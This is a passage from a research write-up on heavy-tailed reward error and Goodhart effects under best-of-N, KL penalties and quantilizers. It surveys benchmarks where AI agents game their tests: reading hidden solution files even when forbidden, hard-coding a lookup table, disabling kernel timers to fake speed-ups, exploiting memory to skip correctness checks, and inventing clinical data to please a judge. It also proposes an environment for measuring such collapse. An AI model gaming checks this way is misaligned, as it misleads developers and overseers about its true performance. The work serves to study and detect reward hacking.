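Error can be measured more directly on problems with known answers. A wrong answer has V = 0, so its whole score is error. Gui and colleagues recommend a log-survival plot of the wrong answers' scores, because the slope at the far right estimates λ, the rate that determines whether best-of-N keeps improving, levels off or returns to the base average.

They did not make this plot for the 65 pairings, because 32 answers per prompt are too few. Combining the prompts would give thousands of wrong answers but could create a heavy tail. If every prompt has Gaussian scores but the spread differs between prompts, the combined scores can exactly follow a Student-t distribution, which is heavy-tailed. A policy can only choose among answers to the prompt it is given, so this combined tail would be misleading. But if the combined tail really is light, no prompt with a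 reasonable share of the sample can have a heavy one, so the Gaussian-looking scores on Llama's text are somewhat more reassuring.

Hsu and colleagues have already generated larger pools, with 4,096 answers per prompt for their maths and multiple-choice questions. If half the answers to a prompt are wrong, the top 5% of the wrong answers provide about 100 scores. For a tail index of 3 (a true ξ of 0.33), a ξ fitted to those scores would have a standard error of about 0.13. That is precise enough to recognise such a tail on many prompts, and averaging over the 512 MATH problems in the study would make the estimate considerably more precise. A tail index of 10 would still be hard to distinguish from an exponential tail on any one prompt.

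Scores for right answers need a separate plot, because the outcome of best-of-N at large N depends on whether right or wrong answers have the heavier tail. This comparison matters less for a KL penalty, because a heavy upper tail in either group is enough to allow high average scores with little KL divergence.

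## Evidence from benchmarks of reward hacking by AI agents

AI agents run code, use tools and work through tasks in many steps, so they have many chances to raise a score dishonestly. Most benchmarks of this behaviour count how often an agent cheats. Few record how much the cheating adds to the score, and the theorems about heavy tails depend on that amount.

If honest runs have no reward error, then for any x above zero

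P(X > x) = P(hack) · P(X > x | hack)

A hack rate estimates only how often hacks occur, not how much error they add. Suppose 100 runs out of 1,000 contain a hack, for a hack rate of 10%. If every hack adds one point of error, the average error across all runs is 0.1. If the amounts instead follow a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 1.1, the average error is 1.1, and the largest hack typically adds around 66 points.

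### Planted exploits

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds exploits to TextArena, a collection of text-based games such as Wordle. The agent gets a mock filesystem that might hold the solution to a puzzle, buggy game code, or a file that lets it read or change its opponent's instructions. A program between the agent and the game checks whether each action triggers an exploit, and returns 1 if it does and 0 if not. Detection is reliable because nobody has to judge afterwards whether the agent cheated.

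A series of games counts as hacked if the agent triggers any exploit in any game. Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate experiment with five models, most hacked more often when the games were harder. But the hack rate doesn't measure how many games in a series were hacked or how much the hacks changed the score.

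Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put the reference solution and tests for each of 89 realistic programming tasks in a folder called "admin" and used file watchers to record whether the agent opened them. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks. A general request to avoid hacking lowered this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solution or test files lowered it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of tasks with no warning, in 59.8% with the general request, and still in 16.3% when the instructions forbade reading the folder.

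Roth and colleagues call these rates a lower bound on hacking, because the watchers detect only planted exploits. But the flag can also overstate reward error. An agent that reads the tests and then writes a correct program deserves its pass, so its error is zero. The note in the folder, as printed, gives the purpose of the files but no instruction to keep out. In one unwarned run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

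Some researchers record both the proxy reward and the true reward. In one environment of *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a model answers multiple-choice questions, some with a hint. The proxy reward is 1 for the hinted answer, and the true reward is 1 for the correct answer. The error on any question is therefore −1, 0 or 1, regardless of the amount of optimisation.

### How often and how much

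*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of the error directly. Its 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agent can see tests of individual features, while held-out tests check whether the features work together. The share of visible tests passed serves as U and the share of held-out tests passed as V, so the gap between them is X.

In the most extreme case they describe, the agent's task was to write a C compiler. It computed the right outputs for the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests, which lowered true reward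 from 43% to zero.

The worst gap between visible and held-out test pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of reference code, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. The 100-point gap is a clear case of selection on a proxy destroying true reward, but it can't be evidence of a heavy tail because the gap can't exceed 100 points, so a worse failure would have looked the same. Most of the gaps didn't come from deliberate cheating. For example, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because the agent had built each feature separately.

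The paper's appendix reprints an earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, whose scores have no such limit. In 43 of its tasks, agents rewrote GPU kernels, the programs that run computations on graphics chips. The proxy was the speedup of the kernel by itself, and the true reward was the speedup of a whole training run using the new kernel. The researchers counted a hack when the kernel got faster but the training run didn't. In another ten tasks, from ALE-Bench, agents had to find better algorithms for problems such as scheduling, with a few test cases as the proxy and the full set as the true reward.

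| Model | Kernels: hack rate | Kernels: average gap | Algorithms: hack rate | Algorithms: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% ± 4.1 | 0.959 ± 0.237 | 55.7% ± 5.8 | 1.843 ± 1.181 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% ± 0.8 | 0.765 ± 0.092 | 43.3% ± 19.3 | 2.239 ± 2.104 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% ± 3.1 | 0.696 ± 0.070 | 33.3% ± 13.1 | 0.827 ± 0.077 |

On the kernel tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often but had the largest average gap. Ranking the models by hack rate would reverse their ranking by average gap. However, the difference in gap size is uncertain, because GPT-5.1-Codex's gap exceeds Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.26 and has a margin of error of 0.24. On the algorithm tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's margin of error is nearly as large as its average gap. A few very large errors could cause that, but so could ordinary variation across ten tasks.

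The kernel gaps also include differences unrelated to cheating. Suppose a kernel accounts for 10% of training time and an agent honestly makes it three times as fast. The kernel's speed improves by 200% but the training run's by only 7%, a gap of 1.93. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that a gap between proxy and true reward depends on the units of both, and suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown from the base policy's. The kernel study doesn't separate that growth from the gap an honest kernel would have.

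Hacking became more common as the search went on. The gap between the share of kernel tasks with an apparent improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. This is again a difference in frequency and doesn't show that individual errors grew, although in some runs the best proxy speed-up kept rising without any real gain.

### Scores without a ceiling

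A pass rate lies between 0 and 1, so its error can't be larger than 1. When an agent collects points over time, the error can grow with the length of the episode. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from StarCraft II, where agents earned points for damaging enemy shields, so they let the shields regenerate and attacked them again. Each cycle added only a limited number of points.

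A speed-up is different because it is a ratio:

speed-up = reference time / measured time

If a timing fault leaves out 99% of the running time, the measured speed-up is 100 times too high, and if it leaves out 99.99%, the speed-up is 10,000 times too high. If the fault spreads measured times evenly down to zero, the chance of a speed-up above s falls in proportion to 1/s, a power law with tail index 1. The average error is then infinite, so even a quantilizer's guarantee fails.

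In practice, run time has a minimum, because starting a program on a graphics chip takes some time even if the program does nothing. Raising the reference time therefore raises the largest possible error. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used kernel benchmark, enlarged many problems because start-up time was obscuring real differences in speed. One reference time rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. If an empty program takes 0.005 milliseconds, the largest fake speed-up on that problem rose from about 3 times to about 1,400 times.

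True speed-ups have an upper limit. The lab calculates that an Nvidia H100 chip needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in a common number format. If the reference program takes 0.2 milliseconds, no kernel that actually does the multiplication can be more than 1.45 times as fast. A reported speed-up of 100 would then contain an error of at least 98.5, and anyone could calculate this without inspecting the code.

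Profit also has no upper limit. If a trading simulator lets an agent buy at an outdated price, the false profit grows with the size of the trade. But the documented cases found on this topic all involve speed.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one of the most extreme cases of reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel. The model's code found the answer the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish. The kernel seemed to run "almost infinitely fast" and gave the correct result.

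METR found cases of reward hacking on one set of tasks, RE-Bench, by inspecting abnormally high scores. That didn't work on another set, HCAST, because scores there can't exceed 1 and a perfect score may be legitimate. For HCAST, METR used a second model to look for cheating.

In another case, the company Sakana AI announced in February 2025 that its automated system could make kernels 10 to 100 times faster. After outsiders failed to confirm this, the company admitted that the system had found a memory exploit that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). *Kevin* (2025), which reports on training a model on KernelBench, describes a similar fault in that benchmark. The tested kernel could reuse the memory where the reference program had just stored the right answer, so a kernel that did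 nothing could pass.

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) at Sakana later measured the effect of such loopholes in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran their own system on 200 KernelBench tasks and found fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Removing the affected tasks lowered the average speed-up from 3.13 to 1.49. One fake speed-up of 120 adds 0.6 to an average over 200 tasks, so a few such errors can account for most of an apparent improvement.

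Models can also learn to exploit these faults during training. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), reinforcement learning produced kernels that ran on a separate stream of instructions, which the timer did not measure. This gave a reported 18-fold speed-up even though the kernels were no faster.

Some benchmarks measure a program's speed-up but publish a score that doesn't show how large it was. GSO, a benchmark of general software optimisation, passes a program if it achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up, so a fake speed-up of 2 and one of 2,000 can both count as a pass. According to *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, up to 30% of a model's attempts were hacks. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) instead use a scale on which 0.5 matches a baseline program and 1.0 is the hardware limit. They flagged 14.5% of submissions as hacks. Both percentages measure how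 often hacks occurred, not how large the fake speed-ups were.

### Which errors affect training

Even a complete list of errors wouldn't show which of them training would amplify. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied this for policy gradient, the usual method of training language models on a reward. In the simplest version of their model, each output has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. During training, the logit of output y changes at the rate

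π(y) · (U(y) − E_π[U])

An output therefore gains most when it is already fairly likely and scores well above average. Shang and colleagues use this to sort reward errors into three kinds:

- **Harmful:** a bad output gets a high reward, or gets a middling reward and starts out more likely than the best output, so that training stalls on it.
- **Benign:** the mistaken reward is still below the initial average, or the output is very unlikely under the base policy.
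- **Beneficial:** a mediocre output that starts out more likely than the best one gets too low a reward, so training doesn't stall on it.

In one simulation, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. Training on these true rewards first moved almost all the probability to the mediocre output and then stalled. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre output a reward of −1 as well, training went straight to the best output.

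The claim that errors on unlikely outputs are benign matters most when the errors are huge. If an output has probability one in a trillion and a reward 10,000 above average, its logit initially rises at a rate of 10⁻⁸. The logit of an output with probability 0.01 and a reward 1 above average initially rises a million times faster. This supports the view that ordinary training is unlikely to find the policies in Theorem 1, at least when nothing connects the rare outputs to more common ones.

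The formal guarantee is weaker, however. It assumes that all rewards lie between −1 and 1. Training on the proxy then stays close to training on the true reward up to time T if the total probability of the mis-scored outputs is below

2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T))

Here ε is the permitted difference between the two policies, Δ is the largest error, and B is a constant of the model. Multiplying every reward by M has the same effect as training M times as long, so the permitted probability of errors of size M shrinks roughly like e^(−10B²TM). A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any such exponential, so large enough errors fall outside the guarantee. These errors may still be harmless, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

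Shang and colleagues also designed a version of rank accuracy that ignores errors likely to be benign. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary rank accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models could hack 323 of 1,968 tasks in five benchmarks for agents that work in a terminal. These results show where errors exist but, like rank accuracy, don't show which ones training would reinforce or how large they could become.

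### Data that could reveal a tail

To estimate a tail with the methods used for reward models, a researcher needs many individual errors on a scale that allows large ones.

| Source | What is public | Use for estimating a tail |
|---|---|---|
| Hack-Verifiable TextArena | Code and hack rates | Flags contain no sizes |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench | 89 environments and 2,225 records of agents at work | Flags contain no sizes |
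| SpecBench | A plot of the gap in each run, but no table by task | Gaps can't exceed 100 points |
| Kernel study in SpecBench's appendix | Average gaps for each model | Large errors possible, but averages hide them |
| SOL-ExecBench | Problems, scoring program and leaderboard | Researchers could collect new kernels and time them |
| Sakana AI's kernel archive | Several kernels per task, with speed-ups | Large errors possible, with a score for each kernel |

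The archive released with Sakana AI's *The AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) looks the most useful. It contains the proxy scores, and a researcher could estimate the errors by timing the same kernels with a corrected program. But an evolutionary search produced these kernels by repeatedly building on the fastest ones. The theorems concern the tail of the error under the base policy, and the search could have made that tail much heavier. A fair estimate would need kernels that the model wrote before any selection.

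None of these benchmarks applies a KL limit or a quantilizer to its agents. In the kernel study, the search keeps high-scoring candidates and builds on them for 100 steps. If each step kept the best of five attempts, selection could make a particular sequence of choices up to 5¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁷⁰) times as likely. Picking the best of 100 finished programs would make any given program at most 100 times as likely.

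The benchmarks also rarely test the model as it was before training, so they can't show whether true reward fell back to its original level. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, and cautions that both rates come from one family of models on one set of tasks. These rates also measure only how often the models cheated.

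## Designing an environment that can show the collapse

A test of catastrophic Goodhart needs a heavy tail, an error that stays fixed for each output, and a trained policy. Each published experiment lacks at least one of these. The design below combines all three in one small environment. No source proposes the whole design, and its predicted results are calculated, not measured.

### The task and the errors

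The policy writes a six-digit number. The true reward V is 1 if the number is even and 0 if it is odd. The base policy picks every digit at random, so it has a million equally likely outputs and gets V = 1 half the time. The task is deliberately simple, so V is easy to compute for every output. A policy can get V = 1 every time by picking its last digit at random from only the even digits, which gives a KL divergence of 0.7 nats from the base policy.

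The proxy reward U is V plus an error from one of four distributions.

| Condition | Error | Typical largest error in a million | Chance of ranking a right number above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Standard deviation 0.87 | 4 | 79% |
| Laplace | Scale 0.61 | 8 | 82% |
| Student-t | 3 degrees of freedom, scale 0.5 | 50 | 86% |
| Dependent Gaussian | Standard deviation 0.71 for right numbers, 1 for wrong ones | 5 | 79% |

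Every error averages zero at both levels of V and has an overall variance of 0.75. Since V has a variance of 0.25, U has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with V in all four conditions. Gui and colleagues matched their simulated errors in much the same way. The dependent condition lets the test distinguish a heavy tail from error that depends on true reward.

Proxies matched on correlation can still differ in how accurately they rank pairs of numbers. A Student-t error with this variance is usually small and occasionally very large, so a proxy with that error ranks pairs more accurately than one with Gaussian error. Anyone who chose a proxy by its accuracy on pairs would therefore choose the Student-t one. A designer who worries about this could run a second set of conditions that match rank accuracy instead of correlation.

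The designer draws one error for each number and stores it, so a policy that finds an overrated number can return to it. This seems closer to how real exploits work. In series of ten Wordle games, Roth and colleagues saw models take several games to discover a planted exploit and then use it almost every time. Drawing a new table of a million errors creates a new version of the task, and the predictions below are averages over many tables.

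### What best-of-N should show

| N | Gaussian: share right | Laplace | Student-t | Dependent Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 84% | 86% | 77% |
| 100 | 96% | 84% | 78% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 84% | 66% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 84% | 58% | 44% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 84% | 54% | 24% |

A test that stopped at N = 10 couldn't distinguish Gaussian error from Student-t error. At N = 1,000, the Student-t and dependent conditions have both lost much of their gain and look alike. They separate at N = 10,000, where true reward is below the base level of 50% with dependent error but not with Student-t error. Quantilizers should show the same pattern. With Student-t error, the share correct is 76% at q = 0.01, 64% at q = 0.001 and 57% at q = 0.0001. With dependent error, it is 73%, 59% and 40%.

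With all the scores stored, the designer can calculate each number's chance of winning from its rank and get these figures without drawing any samples. The results still vary from table to table, because at N = 100,000 only the top few dozen numbers have much chance of winning. Using a hundred tables would reduce the standard error at that N to about one percentage point, enough to distinguish 54% from 50%.

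### Choosing how rare the large errors are

If every error comes from the Student-t distribution, the fall begins almost immediately. To study a rarer fault, the designer can use Student-t errors for some of the numbers and Gaussian errors for the rest. The two distributions have the same variance, so the correlation stays at 0.5 whatever the proportion.

| Share with Student-t error | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
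|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78% | 66% | 58% | 54% |
| 10% | 94% | 88% | 67% | 58% |
| 1% | 96% | 97% | 91% | 70% |
| None | 96% | 98% | 99% | almost 100% |

The bound on hidden defects guarantees only that a fault in a share η of outputs has little effect while N is well below 1/η. In this environment, the fall appears only when N is much larger than 1/η. With a 1% share, 1/η is 100, but best-of-N is still near its peak at N = 1,000. This is because a Student-t error is usually no larger than a Gaussian one, so most of the affected outputs do no harm.

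A designer limited to N = 1,000 should therefore make at least 10% of the errors Student-t. At a 10% share, true reward has already dropped by about six points by that N. Once Student-t errors fill the top ranks, a quantilizer behaves as if every error were Student-t and it were using q/η instead of q, where η is the share of Student-t errors. With a 1% share, it is right 64% of the time at q = 0.00001, the same as at q = 0.001 when every error is Student-t.

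### Four methods on the same scores

The designer can also calculate the best policy under a penalty directly, which separates the effect of the penalty from the accidents of training. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, did this for a KL penalty on questions with two possible answers. With a million outputs it is still easy. The weights for a KL penalty are e^(U/β), as before. For a limit on chi-squared divergence, Zhang and colleagues derive

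weight = max(U − τ, 0)

Outputs that score below the cut-off τ get no probability, and those above it gain probability in proportion to their score. A looser limit allows a higher cut-off.

| Method | Gaussian: share right | Laplace | Student-t | Dependent Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, best β | almost 100% | 84% | 54% | 73% |
| KL penalty, β near zero | almost 100% | 84% | 52% | 9% |
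| Chi-squared divergence of 9 | 91% | 84% | 85% | 77% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 (same divergence) | 90% | 84% | 87% | 78% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | 97% | 84% | 75% | 71% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 (same divergence) | 97% | 84% | 76% | 73% |

In the Student-t column, no value of β makes the KL penalty work well, although a quantilizer using the same scores is right 87% of the time. The highest-scored number typically scores about 50, and always writing it gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, so the score outweighs the penalty once β falls below about 4. The policy then always writes that number, which has only about a 50% chance of being even. At higher β, the penalty is so strong that the policy hardly improves.

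Chi-squared limits and quantilizers behave almost identically here. Both do well under a strict limit and fall back towards the base level as the designer loosens it.

Six digits are too few to reproduce the tiny divergences of Theorem 1. With divergence capped at 0.1 nats, the best policy raises proxy reward by about 0.7 under Student-t error, compared with 0.45 under Gaussian error. With 12-digit numbers, the largest error is around 5,000, and the same cap allows a rise of roughly 25. The best policy is then right 50.1% of the time, compared with 61% under Gaussian error. A trillion errors are too many to store, but a hash function (a fixed rule that turns each number into a random-looking one) can generate each error when needed and always give the same error for the same number.

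These calculations describe the best policy, which training may not find, so the designer should also train a learner. At β = 1, a number needs a score of about 15 to outweigh the KL penalty for concentrating on it. The base policy writes a number with a score that high about once in 20,000 attempts. The learner should first improve to about 73% accuracy and collapse only after it has found such a number, so the run should last for a few hundred thousand samples on each table. If only 1% of numbers have Student-t errors, scores that high are so rare that many tables won't contain one, and a KL experiment with six digits would not show the failure at all.

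The learner should use raw rewards, because GRPO's rescaling removes most of the tail and could spoil the training run. True reward may also fail to rise because training has stalled on a bad output with a middling score, one of the harmful errors Shang and colleagues list. The proxy reward also stops rising during a stall, whereas in a collapse it keeps rising or jumps.

The experiment has to test all the methods on the same reward errors. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to their rewards, they reported only runs with Rényi penalties of order 2 and above. True reward did not collapse, but without a KL run for comparison, the result can't show whether the KL penalty would have failed.

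An environment that gives every number a separate error tests only isolated exploits, which the policy can't reach by following gradually rising scores. To test exploits it can reach that way, the designer could make the error grow with some feature that the policy can increase step by step, as in the experiment that rewarded the word "the".

### Clipping and rescaling

Suppose the designer replaces every score with its quantile u, which runs from 0 to 1. The ranking stays the same, so best-of-N and quantilizers give the same results, but the KL-penalised policy changes completely. It now weights outputs by e^(u/β), which near the top of the ranking is almost the same as best-of-N's weighting, u^(N−1), with N = 1/β. With Student-t error, the policy is therefore right about 86% of the time at β = 0.1, 78% at β = 0.01 and 66% at β = 0.001.

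Removing the enormous scores therefore raises the KL penalty's best result from 54% to about 86%, but the developer still has to stop in time.

Hard clipping lowers every score above a cap to the cap, which creates ties. If best-of-N breaks these ties at random, it behaves roughly like a quantilizer. With Student-t error and a cap of 1.5, the top 11% of numbers tie, and best-of-N accuracy levels off at 87% however large N becomes. With a cap of 10, accuracy keeps falling until it reaches 58%. Hard clipping can therefore protect best-of-N where a smooth transform can't, but only if the cap is low enough, and the right cap depends on the error.

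Ties also arise by accident. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, the S-shaped sigmoid function rounds to exactly 1 for every score above about 6, so it clips high scores even though it is strictly increasing mathematically. Even without clipping, Gui and colleagues found ties in 73% of prompts for the typical pairing of task and reward model, though only 7% of prompts had a tie at the boundary of the top four answers. They averaged the correctness of tied answers, which gives the same expected result as breaking ties at random. Breaking ties by length or list position could favour one kind of answer.

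A more basic problem is that clipping can make a worse strategy look better when true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as it is for the stock-trading agent that Kwa and colleagues describe. Suppose one strategy earns 1 every day. Another earns 3 on 99% of days and loses 1,000 on the rest, for an average loss of about 7. If the developer clips daily profit to between −5 and 5, the second strategy appears to earn 2.92 on average and looks better than the first. Smooth squashing has the same problem because it preserves the order of daily profits but not necessarily the order of their averages.

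Clipping is harmless when the reward was never the real goal, as in the Atari games that Kwa and colleagues mention, where researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. The even-number task has a bounded true reward, so clipping can't hurt it in this way. A designer who wants to recommend clipping for trading or similar work would have to repeat the test with a heavy-tailed V.

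### What to report

Someone reading the results should be able to check whether the test could have found a collapse. That requires:

- the proxy and true reward of the base policy and of every optimised policy, at every N, q and β, including settings past the peak
- the distribution of the injected error, its largest value in each table, and the largest value that each learner actually sampled
- the KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and largest probability ratio of each policy
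- the true-reward curve predicted before the run, next to the measured one
- intervals that allow for having chosen the peak after seeing the data
- how the designer handled ties, clipping and any rescaling of rewards during training
- whether anyone used true reward to choose a setting or a stopping point.

The Gaussian condition should be included even if true reward doesn't fall in it. If true reward falls there too, something other than the tail is causing the drop, such as a bug or unstable training.

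### Injected error and natural error

This design draws reward errors from a Student-t distribution, whereas the errors of real reward models have causes, such as a bias toward polished code, and similar outputs tend to share them. The declines researchers have seen with trained reward models also seem to come more from dependence than from heavy tails. A collapse in the even-number task would confirm the theory and show how each method fails, but it wouldn't show that any product is at risk.

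Zhang and colleagues give a more natural example of extreme scores. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by directly feeding it token sequences that didn't have to make sense. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian. These scores kept rising while a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the separate model's scores levelled off instead. But this tail comes from a policy already trained on the reward, and the base policy's tail could be much lighter. It is also unclear how well a separate reward model can judge text that may be gibberish.

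The alternative is to audit natural error by collecting true labels for a real system's outputs and comparing them with the system's scores. This measures the error a developer cares about, but labels are expensive and the base policy rarely produces the outputs that matter.

Dandapanthula and colleagues asked a language model 58 trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer, and scored the replies with a judge that preferred agreement. Before optimisation, the model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising against the judge, with a KL penalty of β = 0.25, raised that to 37.7%. Labelling 256 of the model's own answers and using the labels to correct the judge still left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right and the judge's mistakes were on wrong answers.

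Their solution is to label outputs from a different distribution, which they call the envelope. It starts from the policy that optimising the current judge would produce and gives extra weight to outputs that are rare under that policy. With 256 labels chosen this way, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Seeing every right and wrong answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model. The ratio is close to what their theory predicts. If K overrated outputs together make up a share ε of what the base policy writes, finding them all takes about (K/ε)·log K samples from the base policy but about K·log K from the envelope.

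The method also helped on a more realistic task, writing clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, so the model learned to invent vital signs. The share of notes with three or more invented signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training when the eight labelled notes came from the base model, but ended at 1.0% when they came from the envelope. Another language model supplied the labels in place of physicians.

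This approach has two drawbacks for measuring a tail. First, its guarantee holds only if the judge's error varies by no more than a fixed amount from one output to another, which excludes the errors that make a tail heavy. Dandapanthula and colleagues say that this assumption usually can't be verified. Second, because the envelope deliberately oversamples suspicious outputs, large errors appear more common in the raw labels than they are. A developer could correct for this by weighting each label by the output's probability under the base policy divided by its probability under the envelope, but the estimate would be noisier.

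Developers can check how far to trust an audit by planting errors for the auditors to find. Before auditing a reward model on maths problems with known answers, a developer could add Student-t errors to 1% of its scores, keeping each answer's error the same every time it is scored. The developer would then run the whole audit without telling the auditors which scores had changed. If the auditors missed the planted errors, they would probably also miss natural ones of the same size and rarity, so a clean result on the original scores would be little evidence that such errors were absent.
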